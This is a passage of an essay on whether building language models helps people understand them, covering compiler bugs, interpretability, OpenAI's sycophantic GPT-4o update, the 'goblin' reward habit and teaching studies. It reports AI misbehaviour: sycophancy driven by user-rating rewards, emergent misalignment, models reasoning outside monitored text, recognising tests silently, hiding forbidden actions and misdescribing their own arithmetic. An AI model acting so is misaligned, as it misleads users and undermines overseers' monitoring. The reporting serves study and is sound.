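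Compilers don't fully hide their workings from programmers either, and this can be dangerous. C leaves the result undefined when a signed integer grows too large for its storage, so a compiler may assume that this never happens. Yang and colleagues report that several compilers treat (x+1) > x as always true, even though the same compilers turn the largest integer plus one into the smallest. In another case, programmers tidying up some code made it shift a number by 32 places on a machine with 32-bit integers, which C also leaves undefined, and the compiler then removed a security check. The programmers could not have explained the removal from their own code alone, but they could find the explanation in the C standard.

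As abstractions, language models leak more often than compilers do. Most programmers can go for months without thinking about their compiler, but chatbot users often run into odd behaviour. *CS336 Lecture 1* also describes the abstractions as still evolving, so people can't learn them just once. By Spolsky's reasoning, this makes it more important to learn the layer below, but many of the leaks come from a layer that nobody can read.

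| What a user notices | Where the cause lies | Can anyone read it there? |
|---|---|---|
| A long conversation costs more than expected | The software that resends the transcript | Yes |
| One prompt gives different answers at temperature zero | The order of sums on the server's chips | Yes, with access to the server's code |
| The chatbot miscounts letters | The tokenizer and the weights | The tokenizer's part only |
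| The chatbot invents a dissertation title | The sampling code, the rewards and the weights | The code and the rewards, and a little of the weights |
| The chatbot solves one problem and fails a near copy | Mostly the weights | Hardly any of it |

Spolsky's advice works for the first two rows and partly for the third. A database server can show the steps it uses to run a slow query. Interpretability research is the nearest equivalent for a language model, and it can trace some of the computations behind an answer but misses most of them. Writing a small training program would help a developer understand the cost of long conversations, although an explanation of resending and caching would help as much. Writing the program would not help much with the last row.

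### Bugs that the authors didn't know about

Even people who write all the rules may not know how the rules behave together. In three years of testing compilers with Csmith, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested, including several routinely used to produce code for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid program and translated some valid program wrongly without warning. GCC is one of the most widely used compilers, and its developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which meant fixing them before the next release.

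One bug affected a three-line function that compares two small numbers, 1 and 255, and returns whether the first is larger. The correct result is 0, for no, but a version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled it to return 1, for yes, at every level of optimisation. The two numbers had different types, and the eight binary digits that mean 255 in one type mean −1 in the other, which would explain the wrong answer. Ubuntu's developers had modified this version heavily, and the original GCC didn't have the bug.

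The researchers also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had mathematically proved much of it correct, and found bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover. They add that automated proof tools can't catch many of the bugs in optimising compilers, because nobody wrote down the precise specifications that the tools would have to check. So contrasting a compiler that has a complete specification with a model that has none oversimplifies the difference. The C standard covers what a compiled program should do, but a compiler's developers may never have spelled out the requirements for many of its internal steps.

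Csmith therefore supports the case for studying behaviour, even where that case should be weakest. The developers of these compilers understood them as well as anyone, yet they learned about the bugs from outsiders who tested the compilers without relying on their source code. Knowing the source code became very useful once a test had failed. Developers had fixed most of the reported bugs in GCC and in LLVM, another widely used compiler, by the time the paper appeared. Random testing of a chatbot can also find many failures, but it seldom leads an engineer to a rule that needs correcting.

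Most programmers never write a compiler. They can ignore how their compiler works because it follows a public standard and rarely fails on ordinary code. Chatbots fail much more often and have no comparable standard, so the comparison gives less support than it might seem to those who favour studying a model's behaviour over building one. However, writing a small language model wouldn't give users a standard to rely on either.

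### The most compact description available

The builders' best reply comes from a paper about brains, Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and that teachers and students understand those lines. After training, researchers can also inspect all of the network's millions of weights, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to explain how it tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, for now, people understand such networks best through the code that trains them, and suggest that neuroscientists should likewise pay more attention to how brains develop and learn.

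Their argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has no such short list. Each rule in a Go book helps a little, but the rules leave much of the game uncovered. Recognising ordinary objects seems to be more like Go. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers couldn't readily compress networks for one standard image test below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people couldn't understand even the compressed versions.

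They attribute this to the world, which contains many facts that no general principle implies. An adult knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. A system that knows these facts has to store them. The birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument are facts of the same kind, and no short explanation can replace millions of them.

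Lillicrap and Kording also say they would change their minds if there were a good "intermediate language" for trained networks, which would let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it. This standard is close to Feynman's "What I cannot create, I do not understand." But it counts against the claim that building a language model means understanding it, since the people who train one could not have written its weights themselves.

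Lillicrap and Kording had image classifiers, Go programs and GPT-2 in mind in 2019, and interpretability has advanced a good deal since. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a growing collection of results, but still calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" because researchers agree on little of the overall framework. It also recounts how a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday and found that a network that had seemed only to memorise its examples had suddenly begun to solve new ones. During this change, called grokking, the network usually becomes simpler inside, as if a rule had replaced a list. Some of what networks learn can therefore have a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording expected compact models to work where the world itself is simple, and grokking fits that view, but it is little evidence that a model's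 knowledge of dissertation titles can be described compactly.

Their argument supports learning how models are trained, but it gives little reason to insist on writing the program. They say that students gain a meaningful understanding by studying these systems in class, and a reader can follow a page of clear code without having written it. They value knowing the architecture and the learning rule mainly because it helps people change the system. Someone with only the finished weights could do little with them beyond the task the network already performs.

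The description is also compact only if it leaves out the data. Microgpt's code doesn't determine its weights without the list of names it trains on, and a large model needs trillions of tokens. Reading one trillion tokens of English at 250 words a minute, with no breaks, would take about 5,700 years. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can take in a network's data as a whole, yet much of what users want to know about a model depends on that data.

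### Where the comparison still works

The tokenizer is the part of a language model most like the multiplication rule. Its list of merges comes from counting pairs in a body of text, so no programmer chose them, but the finished list is readable and the program applies it in a fixed order. Someone can therefore explain exactly why "123" became "12" and "3" in one model and three separate digits in another, or why "hello" has a different token when a space comes before it. The program can also convert the tokens back and check that it recovers the original text. CS336 students who write a tokenizer learn about it much as Ghuloum's students learn about their compiler.

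The same is true of the sampling code, the training loop and the software that manages a conversation. People who change these parts have as good a reason to write one themselves as compiler engineers have to write a small compiler. They will meet bugs that cross several layers. The engineer on the blog Made of Bugs considers these the hardest to find, and a team needs someone who can move between the layers to deal with them.

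That engineer also warns against wanting to understand everything. He once needed a web address that would run a small program on Amazon's servers, and thinks copying a tutorial would have taken about half an hour. He insisted on understanding each component first, ended up with 30 pages of documentation open and an address that returned only errors, and gave up. Amazon's engineers had written every part of that system, so he could have understood it with enough patience. A chatbot user who wants to know why the model produced one title rather than another may spend just as long reading code that doesn't contain the answer.

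## How well the makers of models can predict and explain them

Even the engineers who build language models at large AI companies can only partly predict and explain them. These engineers write the training program, choose the data and the rewards, and can inspect and change the weights. They can forecast some things about their models precisely, but the models' behaviour often surprises them, and they can explain only a small part of what the models compute.

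### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later the company began withdrawing it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had tested and why it released the update anyway.

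OpenAI had run the model on large sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results were generally good. In an A/B test, it had also given the update to a small number of ChatGPT users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those with the update seemed to like it. The safety tests were mostly for harm that a malicious user could do. Staff who knew well how the company wanted its models to behave had spent time talking to the new version, and some of them said it felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. The company released the update despite the unease of a few testers because the test results were good, and later called this "the wrong call".

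OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, added up to a sycophantic model. One of them introduced a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to replies. A made-up example shows how such a reward can tip the balance. Suppose the training program calculates

total reward = main reward + f × thumbs reward

where f sets how much the thumbs count. The main reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The frank reply leads by 0.2 on the first and trails by 0.4 on the second, so the flattering reply wins as soon as f is above 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. OpenAI's engineers knew their own version of f, because they had chosen it. They evidently didn't know how far users' thumbs would favour flattery, and reading the training code could not have told them, because that is a fact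 about the users.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to revealing the problem, because it partly measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. Talking to the model brought staff closer to identifying the problem than the statistics did, as one would expect from Askell's argument for conversation. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

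### Narrow training with broad effects

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, may begin to give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It can surprise developers, who might expect the model only to write worse code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, since the same model will answer some test questions much worse than others.

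Nobody could infer this from the training program, which only lowers the loss on the examples it receives. In principle, many sets of weights might fit those examples equally well, and some might leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a solution in one case by changing the learning schedule, which controls the size of the weight adjustments at each point in training. They found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training examples and on unrelated test questions had much in common, which suggests that training shifted the model in a general direction instead of adding an isolated habit.

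More encouragingly for makers, one result shows that the unevenness is at least partly predictable. The model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. But the prediction requires measurements from inside the model as well as knowledge of the recipe, and only someone who already suspected the problem would think to take those measurements.

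### Can experts tell which idea will work?

Liang warned his Stanford students that a course could teach them only some of the intuitions about which choices work. Experienced researchers should have more. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this by describing two ideas from the same research paper and asking which had done better on most of the paper's tests. The two ideas always had the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training.

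Twenty-five researchers judged 45 such pairs, with five people on each pair. They worked in the fields the pairs came from, had published 18.6 papers on average, and spent about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues then used these same results to pick the best researcher on each topic, and even this group was right only 60% of the time.

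The experts didn't agree with each other much either. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority on that pair 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. Five people answering by coin toss would match their own majority 69% of the time, because at least three of the five are always in it.

A version of GPT-4.1 did better, getting 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4%. Wen and colleagues had trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given it a tool for finding older papers. On their full test of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without this training. Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help. Its accuracy was then 48%, perhaps because the reasoning it learned from was poor. The best forecaster in the study had learned from a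 record of which ideas had won, without any explanation of why. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes similar training on 11,488 pairs for much smaller models, with 8 billion weights.

The comparison between the experts and the model is weaker than it looks from the percentages. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be from 35% to 63%, and the model's from 50% to 77%. The selected pairs were also harder than most, and the model did much worse on them than on the full test, so the experts might do better than chance on ordinary pairs. Researchers also seldom have to guess in their own work, because they can try both ideas on a small model first. Still, the experts' long experience of language model research gave them no visible advantage in close decisions about the recipe.

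### Forecasting the loss

Makers do much better at predicting a model's loss. They do this by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models. Suppose the first small model has a loss of 3.50, a second with ten times as much computation has 3.10, and a third with ten times as much again has 2.78. (These numbers are made up.) The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the next by 0.32, which is 80% as much. If that pattern continues, the next two increases will lower it by about 0.26 and 0.20, so a model with 100 times the computation of the third should have a loss of about 2.32. The usual formula for such a curve is

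loss = L∞ + A × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation, L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation the developers used, and A and b are constants that they fit to the small runs. In this example L∞ is 1.5. The forecast assumes that the rest of the recipe stays the same or scales up in a regular way.

A model's loss is easier to forecast than its behaviour, partly because the loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens. Someone who knew that microgpt's loss would end near 2.37 still wouldn't know that the model would invent the name "karai". A tendency to flatter people or to recommend something dangerous may hardly affect the average.

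In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. He suggested that AI companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their models, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's equivalent record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that teaches them to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. He adds that the measure is easy to game and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

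Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much models improve in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Among open models that reason in writing before they answer, general ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the ability of the best open models (95% range of 35% to 75%). By this estimate, progress would continue at about half its recent pace even if pretraining loss stopped falling. Ivanov doesn't know whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

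The gap is probably wider for behaviour. Each of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o involved new post-training, so the sycophantic version could have had the same pretraining loss as the one it replaced.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Makers who can't predict a model's behaviour might still be able to explain it by looking inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this at Anthropic on the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of the model's neurons, the small units in its layers, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first, using 30 million "features" that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others in producing the answer.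 Because the graph describes the imitation, they then tested it on the real model by suppressing or swapping features and checking whether the answer changed as expected, a method similar to activation patching.

One of the prompts was "36+59=". Nobody had programmed the model to add, and the researchers could think of two obvious ways it might do so. It might have memorised the answers, or it might have learned the method that children learn at school. They found that it used two routes at once:

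- On one route, the features were approximate. One stood for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and it led to another for a sum near 92.
- On the other route, the features covered only the last digits. One stood for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and it led to another for a sum ending in 5.

The two results together give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their graph for this longer prompt showed the same two routes as before, with no carrying. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. A user who asks a chatbot how it reached an answer may therefore get a description of how a person would have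 done it.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model wasn't asked for a sum, such as in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model used some of the same addition features to predict that year. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is a surprisingly complete explanation of how the model predicted the year, but it doesn't cover the rest of the reference.

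Anthropic's researchers had full access to Claude, but their results often surprised them. They expected, and set out to show, that Claude writes rhyming verse word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Instead, they found that after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the next line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

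Lindsey and colleagues also report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even in those cases the explanations are far from complete, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. They add that finding nothing wrong with a model this way would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because they could easily have missed the important part.

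Anthropic's researchers could do this work because they had Claude's weights, which the company doesn't publish. But they didn't need to have written the program that trained Claude, and researchers elsewhere apply related methods to open models that other people trained. For understanding what happens inside a model, having access to it and good tools for studying it seems to matter more than having built it.

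### The turn away from full explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms. Jack Lindsey, a member of the team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months.

Most of Lindsey's reasons for the change come from problems with current models. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't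 allowed to take. When that happens, the company needs to find out why and can't wait for a complete theory of the network.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to choosing practical problems and measuring whether their methods help solve them.

One of Anthropic's newer tools turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. The first writes a description of a vector from inside the model, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information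 about the vector. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool picked up cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it.

This training doesn't require the sentences to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools also explain less than the addition graph did, because a sentence may show that the model has recognised a test without showing how it did so or how that affected its answer.

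Some researchers still pursue the larger aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that neurons are much easier to understand than they thought. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Now at the interpretability company Goodfire, he estimates from a preliminary audit that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed by association. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", even though that phrase doesn't contain "iy".

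Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in it. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study networks without first training an imitation. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer, as the addition study did for one sum. But it is too early to conclude that nobody will ever fully explain a large model.

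### Tracing the goblins

Builders can reply that prediction is too strict a test of understanding. Compiler developers didn't predict the bugs that Csmith found, but they could fix most of them because they knew the source code. The makers of a language model likewise have its training data, its rewards and a record of what it produced during training. They can search these for the cause when something goes wrong, whereas outsiders can only speculate.

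OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that the company noticed in its models after release. When users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was too familiar in conversation, staff began checking for odd turns of phrase. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in harmless metaphors. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but a few months later GPT-5.4 was using both words even more.

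OpenAI first looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. A trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which could explain some of this, but not why the goblins increased from one model to the next. Staff therefore compared how each reward had scored responses to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with a goblin or gremlin and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the sets of tasks they checked.

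But OpenAI had used that reward only with the Nerdy instructions, and goblins also appeared without them. In training records, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. This seems to be partly because OpenAI reuses some of a model's responses as examples in later training. When staff searched the examples for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

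OpenAI could do much more than an outsider because it had the rewards and the scored responses. Naboulsi had neither, and so couldn't establish whether rewards had increased invented citations. OpenAI's evidence is still weaker than it would get from training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, and the company says only that the evidence suggests the habit spread from there. It also doesn't say which computations inside the model led from a playful style to goblins in particular. But it found the cause in the model's training, and that may well be enough to fix the problem.

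OpenAI found the explanation too late for its next model, GPT-5.5, which had already begun training. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI dealt with them by adding an instruction to the hidden text that Codex gives the model.

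### What one engineer knows and what the company knows

A model's makers are many people, none of whom built the whole model. For each major update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small adjustments independently and then combined them. Someone who worked on how ChatGPT remembers past conversations could easily have known little about the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nobody in the NeurIPS audience described earlier answered a question about how PyTorch passes work to the chip, which suggests that such gaps are common.

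In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's staff knew more than the company acted on. Some researchers were already studying how models mirror users and how users come to depend on them emotionally, but this work wasn't yet part of the checks before a release. OpenAI's published model guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and testers had noticed something wrong. The staff already knew enough to write a test for flattery, and OpenAI might have caught the problem in advance with just one.

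OpenAI had the data to explain the goblins before its staff knew the explanation. The scores that favoured creatures had existed since training, but no one had compared them. Staff used Codex to help compare them, and OpenAI gained new tools from the investigation for examining how its models behave.

Companies share little of this with other model builders. Kaplan notes that they rarely publish even their pretraining loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that releasing OpenAI's figures took some thought because they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Training data and rewards would reveal far more. An engineer who left OpenAI before the investigation would understand well how to train a model, and could probably write another training program, but would have had no way to find out where the goblins came from.

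## What people learn by building a small model, and what carries over to large ones

The engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic could study large models and the records of their training. People who build a small model in a class or at home have much less to study, and researchers have only recently begun to measure what they learn. The most direct study so far took place in a first-year computing course at a Finnish university.

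### Before and after a homework task

*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes the Little Language Machine, a web page that trains a model of two to four million weights on a student's laptop. The student picks a text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, chooses the model's size and starts training. The student can watch the loss change on the screen, and within minutes the output goes from random characters to increasingly coherent text.

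Students did this as homework, before the course had covered machine learning. They answered the same two questions before and after, about how and why language models sometimes produce text that is wrong or makes no sense. Pope and Tedre sorted the answers of the 162 students who completed every step. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

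Changes that large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the homework may not have caused all of them. The study had no comparison group, so the answers might have changed as much in a class that spent the time reading a good explanation. The students chose a text and some settings but wrote no code, so the result can't show whether programming a model teaches more than training one. The result also concerns how students explained errors, which may have little to do with how they use a chatbot.

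Some of the new explanations may also be wrong about ChatGPT. Students often wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short. That was true of the models they had just trained, and the tool they used shows whether a text is large enough for the chosen model. But a chatbot trained on trillions of tokens invents dissertation titles for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues blame facts that are rare in the training text and tests that reward guessing. Pope and Tedre's category covers any problem with the data, so a student who wrongly applied the small model's problem to ChatGPT would still count as having improved. Conversely, a student who blames a bad web search is wrong about the model, but may be right about a current chatbot whose software does search the web.

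Pope and Tedre call this a pilot study and don't claim that it gave students an expert's understanding. The study is good evidence that people who have watched a model being trained will talk more about data and less about searching and translating.

### Workshops for beginners

Other courses have produced weaker evidence. *Building babyGPTs* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai, 2025) is a study of three teenagers who built a small model. *Building to Understand* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger workshop, in which sixteen teenagers spent a week making models that wrote recipes, screenplays and songs. They used Karpathy's nanoGPT, but the organisers had them work on the data and hid the learning algorithm. The teenagers collected texts of 22,000 to 230,000 tokens, trained a model, looked at what it wrote and changed the texts.

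The researchers recorded what the teenagers understood while they worked, which doesn't show how much of it they had learned that week. They found that this understanding was fragmented. A teenager's ideas about how the model worked and about whether it was fair or harmful were often but not always connected, and they depended heavily on the situation. If that is typical, one good answer on a questionnaire is weak evidence that a student will apply the same idea to the next chatbot they use.

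Questionnaires from a course for translators show how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026) reports that 24 participants filled in the first questionnaire and 15 the last. The share who rated their own IT skills as high or very high rose from 20.9% to 40%. The course may have made some people more confident, but the paper points out that the second group probably included more technical people to begin with.

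Beginners can also build a language model without a computer. In *LLMs Unplugged* (2026), participants read a few sentences of a children's book and make tally marks in a grid to show which words follow which. They then roll dice to choose each next word according to the tallies. Later they get booklets with counts taken from 5,000 to 10,000 words of text, which stand in for a pretrained model. The lesson takes 90 minutes and has worked with groups of 5 to 50 people. It teaches random sampling and prediction from counts, which are two of the main things microgpt teaches, though the grid has no attention or gradients.

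### Papert and his critics

Seymour Papert, who helped create the children's programming language Logo, held that people learn especially well when they make something they can show to others, a view he called constructionism. In his book *Mindstorms* (1980), children program a "turtle" to draw shapes. A child who wants to draw a circle can imagine walking in one, notice that this means repeating a small step and a small turn, and write that as a program. Percy Liang's motto for CS336, that you have to build it to understand it, belongs to the same tradition.

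In a 2006 paper, Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that teaching with minimal guidance works badly for beginners, and recommended worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once. Searching for a solution uses up that capacity, so a beginner may reach the answer without learning why it works. In a 1985 study by Sweller and Graham Cooper, students who studied worked examples in algebra later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised by solving problems themselves.

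That advantage appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. Papert hoped that programming would improve children's thinking in general, but in 1984 Roy Pea and Midian Kurland found that children who had spent a year with Logo planned no better than other children. Both results fit Debray's warning that students seldom apply compiler techniques elsewhere unless a teacher points out the connection. However people learn about a small model, they will probably need help to see what it implies about a large one.

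The two sides disagree less about CS336 than they appear to. Students get little starter code, but they get lectures, detailed handouts and automatic tests for each part. They also arrive knowing Python, PyTorch and calculus. Later research found that worked examples help less as people learn more, and that detailed guidance can even hinder those who already know the basics. So the critics' evidence is a good reason not to give the same assignments to a lawyer or a first-year student, but not a strong objection to giving them to CS336's own students.

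For beginners, the evidence favours reading a short program with explanations, then filling in missing lines, then writing a whole program. Karpathy's guide to microgpt can serve as the first step. But most of the research is on school problems that take minutes, while writing a tokenizer can take days.

### Noticing what one can't explain

Builders say that writing a program exposes gaps in understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave some support for this in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks, and then to explain step by step how each works. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write the explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence an illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker, or absent, for procedures such as baking biscuits and for the plots of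 films.

Someone who thinks they understand attention will probably also find gaps in their understanding when they have to code it from scratch. But the people in the experiments found their gaps just by trying to explain a zipper, without building one. A reader who closes the book and writes down how a model gets from "So long and thanks for" to "all" may find many of the gaps that coding would reveal in ten minutes.

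This also complicates the Finnish result. The first questionnaire asked students to explain something, and some may have realised they couldn't and looked it up.

People who train a small model by following a tutorial learn a procedure, and they are probably right to think they could repeat it. They may still overestimate how well they understand why it works. For example, someone can copy the line that divides attention scores by √d, and remember to include it next time, without knowing what would go wrong if they left it out.

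### 192 hours and $353

A serious build takes a lot of time. One person with a full-time job, who finished CS336 from home in December 2025, spent about 16 hours a week for 12 weeks, or 192 hours, and $353 on rented GPUs. Between $150 and $200 of that went on extra experiments. The first two assignments took three weeks each. Most of the third was impossible to do from home because only Stanford students can use the service that runs its training jobs.

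The student's time is worth far more than the computing costs. Even at $15 an hour, 192 hours would come to $2,880, eight times the GPU bill. Experience can greatly reduce the time needed. In *Building LLM Reasoners*, Durrett (2026) tells students that the course's first assignment, adapted from CS336, took him 10 to 12 hours. The student at home, working 16 hours a week, spent about 48 hours on the original CS336 version.

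People who only want to get started can spend much less. According to Stanford's handout for the first assignment, the staff's solution can train a model to write reasonably fluent text in under five minutes on a high-end Apple laptop. For later assignments, Stanford lists GPUs at about $5 to $7.50 an hour and recommends debugging on an ordinary processor before renting a GPU.

### When an AI writes the code

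A student in 2026 can avoid most of those hours by asking an AI agent to write the program. Stanford allows CS336 students to ask chatbots about programming details or general concepts, but not to have them solve an assignment. It also strongly encourages students to switch off AI autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code as they type, because the staff have found that autocomplete makes it "much harder to engage deeply with the content." Stanford gives no figures for this finding, which rests on the judgement of experienced teachers.

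The course also supplies a file instructing AI coding assistants to act as teaching assistants, explaining and giving feedback instead of completing the work (Stanford, 2026). Near the end of the spring course, the file's effect on students' results was not yet known, according to AI Beat (2026). Durrett relies on quizzes about the homework, worth 25% of the grade, and tells students they should be fine if they "didn't just get Claude to do it".

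The best evidence on the question comes from an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They paid 52 professional and freelance programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a random half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write a full solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

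The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without the assistant ran into more bugs. Their median was three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. One common mistake was to call a function without waiting for its result, which produces a warning that is hard to understand without knowing how Trio schedules tasks.

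How people used the assistant made a big difference:

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from the AI, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
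| Started with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may simply have been better programmers. Still, the top row weighs against the claim that people have to write code to understand it. So does the lack of a notable difference in scores between people who typed out the AI's code by hand and people who pasted it. Copying microgpt line by line, as some tutorials recommend, may therefore teach little more than reading it.

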